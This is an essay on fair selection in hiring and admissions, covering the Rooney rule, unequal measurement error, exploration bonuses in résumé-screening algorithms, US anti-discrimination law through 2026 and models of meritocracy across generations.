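An algorithm with a separate formula for each group can correct for a biased test if the results it learns from are accurate. Biased results are a more serious problem. Suppose workers from two groups do equally good work, but supervisors rate 70 percent of the first group as good and only 63 percent of the second. FairBandits would eventually rank the first group higher and give it every job, and more ratings from the same supervisors would reinforce the mistake. The algorithm would satisfy the fairness rule only if quality were defined as a good rating rather than good work.

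Joseph and colleagues' definition assumes accurate data, and they cite Friedler and colleagues as evidence that fairness is hard to achieve without such data. In *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2016), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian distinguish what a selector wants to know, such as a student's ability, from what it can observe, such as a test score. Observations alone don't show how accurately the score reflects the ability, so any guarantee of fairness depends on an assumption about how the two are related.

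An employer that knew the size of the bias could correct each score. Usually it doesn't, and some employers use a cruder remedy.

### The Rooney rule

In 2002 the National Football League began requiring every team hiring a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate. Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and other companies later adopted versions of this "Rooney rule", and in 2020 the league raised its minimum to two, according to *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020). Supporters argue that the rule offsets bias against strong minority candidates. Critics reply that a shortlist without minority candidates may contain the best people, especially when few minority candidates apply, and that interviewing weaker minority candidates could then reinforce the stereotypes the rule is meant to counter.

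*Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when each side is right. In its model, a committee chooses two finalists from a pool with r minority applicants for every majority applicant. Both groups have the same distribution of potential. The committee estimates majority applicants' potential correctly but divides minority applicants' potential by a bias factor b. If both finalists come from the majority, the Rooney rule replaces the weaker one with the committee's highest-ranked minority applicant.

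The share of applicants whose potential exceeds t is t^(−a), with a above 1. This distribution has a long upper tail, like the distribution of citations among scientists. With s = 1 − 1/a and c = r/bᵃ, and with many applicants, the Rooney rule raises the expected total potential of the finalists exactly when

r^(1/a) × [1 − (1 + 1/c)^(−s) × (1 + s/(1 + c))] > s × (1 + c)^(−1−s).

Apart from a common factor, the left side is the average potential of the person the Rooney rule adds to the shortlist, and the right side is the average potential of the person it removes. Both averages count only the cases in which the rule changes the shortlist.

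When a = 2, one applicant in 100 has more than ten times the minimum potential. In that case, if the two groups are equally large, the Rooney rule raises quality when the committee underestimates minority applicants' potential by a factor of more than about 1.85. If there are half as many minority applicants as majority applicants, the factor must be above about 2.9. If there are a quarter as many or fewer, the Rooney rule never raises quality, however biased the committee is.

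The last result is easiest to see with a committee that would never voluntarily choose a minority applicant. With 100 majority applicants, the second best has an average potential of about 8.9. The best of 25 minority applicants also averages about 8.9, so replacing the former with the latter gains nothing on average. The best of 50 averages about 12.6, so the replacement gains a lot. A mildly biased committee, by contrast, would already have chosen most outstanding minority applicants. Those it passes over are often weaker than the finalists it picks, so the Rooney rule makes the shortlist worse on average.

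With more than two finalists, the condition is easier to meet. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if the Rooney rule helps with a given number of finalists, it also helps with one more. They also show how to estimate the bias from a committee's past decisions. If minority candidates have received offers as often as they would under random selection, the estimate is no bias.

Both the condition and the estimate depend on the assumption that potential has the same distribution in the two groups. Kleinberg and Raghavan defend this assumption as the first case to understand, and they argue that in many settings any differences are small compared with the effects of bias. Someone who thinks one group currently has fewer strong candidates for a job because of worse training would reject it for that job, and would treat a low rate of offers to that group as weaker evidence of bias.

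A Rooney rule that raises average quality can still break the meritocratic rule, which applies to each choice separately. The Rooney rule may replace a weaker candidate with a better one on one shortlist and do the opposite on another. But a biased committee already breaks the meritocratic rule whenever it prefers a weaker majority candidate, so the absence of a preference for the minority does not by itself make its choices more meritocratic.

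Some researchers also hope that a committee will become less biased as it repeatedly sees how good minority candidates are. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* considers whether this happens. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) extends the analysis to people who face several biases at once, for example because of both race and sex.

### When some people are harder to judge

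An unbiased evaluation can still be less accurate for one group than for another. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues give the example of admissions officers who judge applicants from their own country's schools more accurately than applicants from abroad.

Suppose an employer receives the same number of applications from each of the two groups in the earlier interviewer example and hires the top 10 percent overall. Ability again follows the same bell curve in both groups (average 0, standard deviation 1), and the errors in the scores have a standard deviation σ of 0.5 for the familiar group and 1.5 for the unfamiliar one.

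On average, someone with score y has an ability of

y / (1 + σ²).

A score of 2 therefore indicates an ability of 1.6 in the familiar group but only 0.62 in the unfamiliar one. The table compares four ways of hiring.

| Hiring policy | Familiar group hired | Unfamiliar group hired | Average ability of those hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for all scores | 4.8% | 15.2% | 1.10 |
| Lower hiring rate at least four-fifths of the higher one | 8.9% | 11.1% | 1.24 |
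| Equal hiring rates | 10% | 10% | 1.27 |
| Highest expected ability, given score and group | 15.2% | 4.8% | 1.33 |

Statistical parity raises the quality of the people hired from 1.10 under a single cutoff to 1.27, because the single cutoff accepts too many applicants from the unfamiliar group who scored well by luck. Emelianov and colleagues prove that parity always raises quality when the groups differ only in the size of the errors in their scores, unless the employer hires exactly half of all applicants, in which case the two policies are the same.

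An employer that already corrects for the errors has nothing to gain from parity. Here its average would fall from 1.33 to 1.27. Emelianov and colleagues show that this loss is bounded and advise policymakers to find out first which kind of selector they are dealing with.

The two cases also differ in who benefits. Employers often know least about minority applicants because they have hired few of them. If such an employer uses a single cutoff, parity raises quality by giving the minority fewer jobs. If the employer corrects the scores, parity gives the minority more jobs and slightly lowers quality. The example supports parity as a remedy for careless scoring, but it isn't a general argument for preferring minorities.

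If the application shows each person's group, only the last policy in the table follows the meritocratic rule. Parity breaks the rule because it accepts people from the unfamiliar group with an expected ability of 0.72 and rejects people from the familiar group with 1.14. The gap is wider under the single cutoff, which accepts people with 0.58 and rejects people with 1.48, so parity comes closer to the rule in this example. If the application doesn't show the group, two people with the same score count as equally qualified, and the single cutoff follows the rule.

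Many employers use scores only to draw up a shortlist and then learn more in interviews. The earlier conference paper, *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, assumes that interviews reveal true ability. Under this assumption, parity on the shortlist improves the final selection if the shortlist is either very long or only slightly longer than the number of jobs. At lengths in between, parity can lower the quality of the selection, but by much less than it raises it in the other cases.

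### Exploration in résumé screening

An employer can also reduce its uncertainty about a group by interviewing more of its members. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested this idea on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science, received between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95 percent of applicants based on their résumés, and only about one in ten interviews led to a hire.

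Li and colleagues trained two algorithms on the interviews from 2016 and 2017 and let them choose among the 39,947 later applicants. Each algorithm picked as many people as the recruiters had. The standard one picked those with the highest predicted chance of being hired after an interview. The other, a version of the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, added to this prediction a bonus of 1.96 times a measure of how much an applicant differed from the people in its data. Both updated their predictions as results came in.

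| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Algorithm with exploration bonus | 24.3% | 27% |
| The same without race, ethnicity or gender data | 14% | slightly below 27% |
| Standard algorithm with group quotas | 19% | about 10% |

About 13 percent of applicants were black or Hispanic. The exploration bonus more than doubled their share of interviews compared with the recruiters' choices and greatly raised the share of interviewees who were hired. The algorithm had no explicit diversity goal, but black and Hispanic applicants received slightly larger bonuses on average because people like them were rarer in the data. When the algorithm couldn't see race or ethnicity, it picked fewer of them but still more than the recruiters did.

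The company never interviewed most of the people the algorithms picked, so Li and colleagues inferred how they would have done from the results of interviewed applicants with similar résumés. This works only if recruiters didn't use relevant information that is missing from the data. That assumption is plausible because recruiters never met the applicants, and strict recruiters chose no better candidates than lenient ones. "Quality" here means that the company's managers would hire the person and the person would accept, so the measure includes any bias among the managers. Only a small number of workers have ratings of later job performance.

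The poor result for quotas calls for particular caution. The quotas required the algorithm to interview about one black or Hispanic person from each batch of 100 applicants, whether the batch contained several strong candidates from these groups or none. Quotas shifted only about a sixth of the interviews from one group to another. Even if all of these had gone from people certain to be hired to people certain to fail, the hiring rate would have dropped from 32 percent to about 15 percent, but it dropped to 10. The rigid batches or errors in the estimates must account for the rest of the drop. A more flexible quota might do much better.

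The meritocratic rule forbids the exploration bonus, which can put a little-known applicant ahead of a better one. It would also forbid the standard algorithm, whose predictions are far too uncertain to justify preferring one person to another. In the training data, the standard algorithm ranked an interviewee who was hired above one who wasn't only 64 percent of the time. With so little data, an algorithm that followed the rule would probably have had to choose interviewees almost at random. About 13 percent of them would then have been black or Hispanic, and the company would have lost most of the improvement in hiring. In this setting, the rule blocks an exploration bonus that appears to have improved both quality and diversity compared with the company's own choices.

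A defender of the rule can point to the people whom exploration disadvantages. Compared with the standard algorithm, the bonus lowered the estimated hiring rate by five percentage points, and some applicants lost interviews to others who were less likely to succeed. The company and later applicants benefited from what the company learned. Li and colleagues also note that the bonuses shrink as data accumulate, so the gains in diversity would not last if minority applicants turned out to be weaker. They found no sign that the gains declined over the 16 months they studied.

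### What American law allows

In 1991, Congress amended Title VII to ban employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban ended "race-norming", in which employers graded people of different races by different standards. It also covers adjustments that make a test more accurate.

In Bent's example, a city promotes firefighters using a written test, which predicts success well for white candidates, and a field test, which predicts it well for everyone else. The city might want to weight the written and field tests 75 to 25 for white candidates and 25 to 75 for others, but this would be illegal. If the city weights both tests equally, a white candidate with 62 on the written test and 90 on the field test scores 76 and beats a black candidate with 60 and 90, who scores 75. With the more accurate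 weights, the white candidate would score 69 and the black candidate 82.5. The city therefore breaks the meritocratic rule if it ranks candidates by equal weights, and it breaks the law if it uses the accurate ones. A lottery would satisfy both the rule and the law.

Courts have made an exception for physical tests, so an employer may, for example, require 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women. Bent also discusses whether a machine-learning algorithm counts as an "employment related test". The legality of a fair algorithm with separate formulas for each group would depend on the answer. An employer also takes a risk if it abandons a test after seeing the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had discriminated by race when it discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because of their disparate impact.

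The Court has been more tolerant of some voluntary plans. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), it allowed a company to reserve half the places in a training program for black workers. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), it allowed a county agency to promote a woman with an interview score of 73 over a man with a score of 75. No woman had held any of the agency's 238 skilled craft jobs. Under the meritocratic rule, the agency probably could not have favored either candidate, because a two-point difference in interview scores is weak evidence of who will do the job better.

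Federal policy has since turned against preferences. In June 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Employment lawyers expected the decision to discourage employers too (HR Dive, 2026). In January 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14173, which revoked a 1965 order that had required federal contractors to practice affirmative action for women and minorities. Contractors' duties towards veterans and people with disabilities rest on separate statutes, which an executive order can't repeal.

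On June 29, 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. The guidelines had permitted plans to correct a "manifest imbalance" in the workforce (Snell & Wilmer, *The U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*). In its announcement, the EEOC (2026) argues that Title VII gives every individual the same protection. Djuric (2026) explains in *EEOC withdraws affirmative action guidance under Title VII* that the agency also relies on *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision on how Title VII applies to members of majority groups. The one-sided version of the meritocratic rule would plainly conflict with this reading of the law.

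DirectEmployers (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend new preferences by showing that they relied in good faith on the guidelines. But the agency can't overrule the Supreme Court, and J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out that *Weber* and *Johnson* still stand. As of December 2026, a voluntary plan modeled on these decisions may therefore still be lawful, but an employer that adopts one takes a considerable risk.

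Courts may restrict race-neutral admissions measures next. A 1997 Texas law offers places at the state's public universities to students near the top of their high school class. This ranks students within groups without mentioning race, and it helps those from schools where few would otherwise get in. Opponents argue that some race-neutral policies are racial preferences in disguise. Walsh (2026), in *Can Public Schools Try to Boost Diversity?*, reports that challenges to race-neutral methods in selective admissions are continuing. The Supreme Court has agreed to decide what evidence such a challenge needs, according to Law360's *Supreme Court To Tackle Admissions Bias Circuit Split*. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the ruling could also affect disparate-impact claims in employment. Willen (2026), in *Will the blue wave reopen job opportunities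 for Black and Hispanic students?*, writes that after the midterm elections in November, some supporters of workplace diversity hoped for a change of policy.

### Preferences when merit is known

Better measurement would not end the dispute, because a university place or a good job gives people new qualifications. Fair decisions today can therefore affect who is qualified in the next generation. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* studies this effect in a model where a college knows everyone's merit exactly.

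Two groups of equal size each contain people of high and low type. The college admits high types first. If it doesn't have enough places for all of them, it divides the places between the groups in proportion to their numbers of high types, so that every high type has the same chance of admission. This follows the meritocratic rule. Attending college makes a person more likely to be a high type afterwards, and the next generation starts with the resulting number of high types in each group.

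Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members, with 500 high types in A and 300 in B, and the college has 600 places. A gets 375 places and B gets 225. If 90 percent of those who attend become high types and 20 percent of those who don't attend do, the gap in high types shrinks on average from 200 people to 105 in one generation and roughly halves in each generation after that. If college matters more, with figures of 95 and 5 percent, the gap first shrinks to 135 and then by only about a sixth per generation. The gap closes in either case, though chance keeps creating new gaps, especially in small populations.

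The gap in the second case no longer closes if the leading group has a slight advantage, for example because its members have better contacts. If every member of that group becomes two percentage points more likely to be a high type, the gap settles at about 110 people per 1,000. This can happen even if the two groups started out identical and chance alone decided which took the lead. In the model, meritocratic selection can sustain such a gap, but the advantage is an assumption, so the model can't be used to estimate how much of any real gap arises this way.

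In this example, a preference between equals would be enough to close the gap. If the college gave each group 300 places, it would still admit only high types. The gap would then disappear in one generation on average, provided neither group had an advantage. The rule forbids this because high types in B would be certain of a place, while those in A would have a 60 percent chance instead of a 75 percent chance.

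Supporters of preferences argue that a small, temporary disadvantage for A's applicants prevents a lasting one for B's. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Miller, which found that temporary affirmative action can produce lasting gains in minority representation. Supporters can add that the lotteries used by the meritocratic rule often reject a better candidate whom the selector can't yet identify.

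Critics reply that a preference, unlike a lottery, lowers some people's chances because of their group. The applicants from A who lose their places did nothing to cause the gap, and some of them may have had fewer opportunities than the people from B who replace them. A preference based on each person's own circumstances would partly answer this objection. Where the selector has to accept less qualified people to close a gap, patients, customers or fellow workers may be worse off. If the leading group keeps an advantage outside the college, the gap will reopen once the preference ends, so a temporary measure may have to become permanent unless someone removes that advantage.
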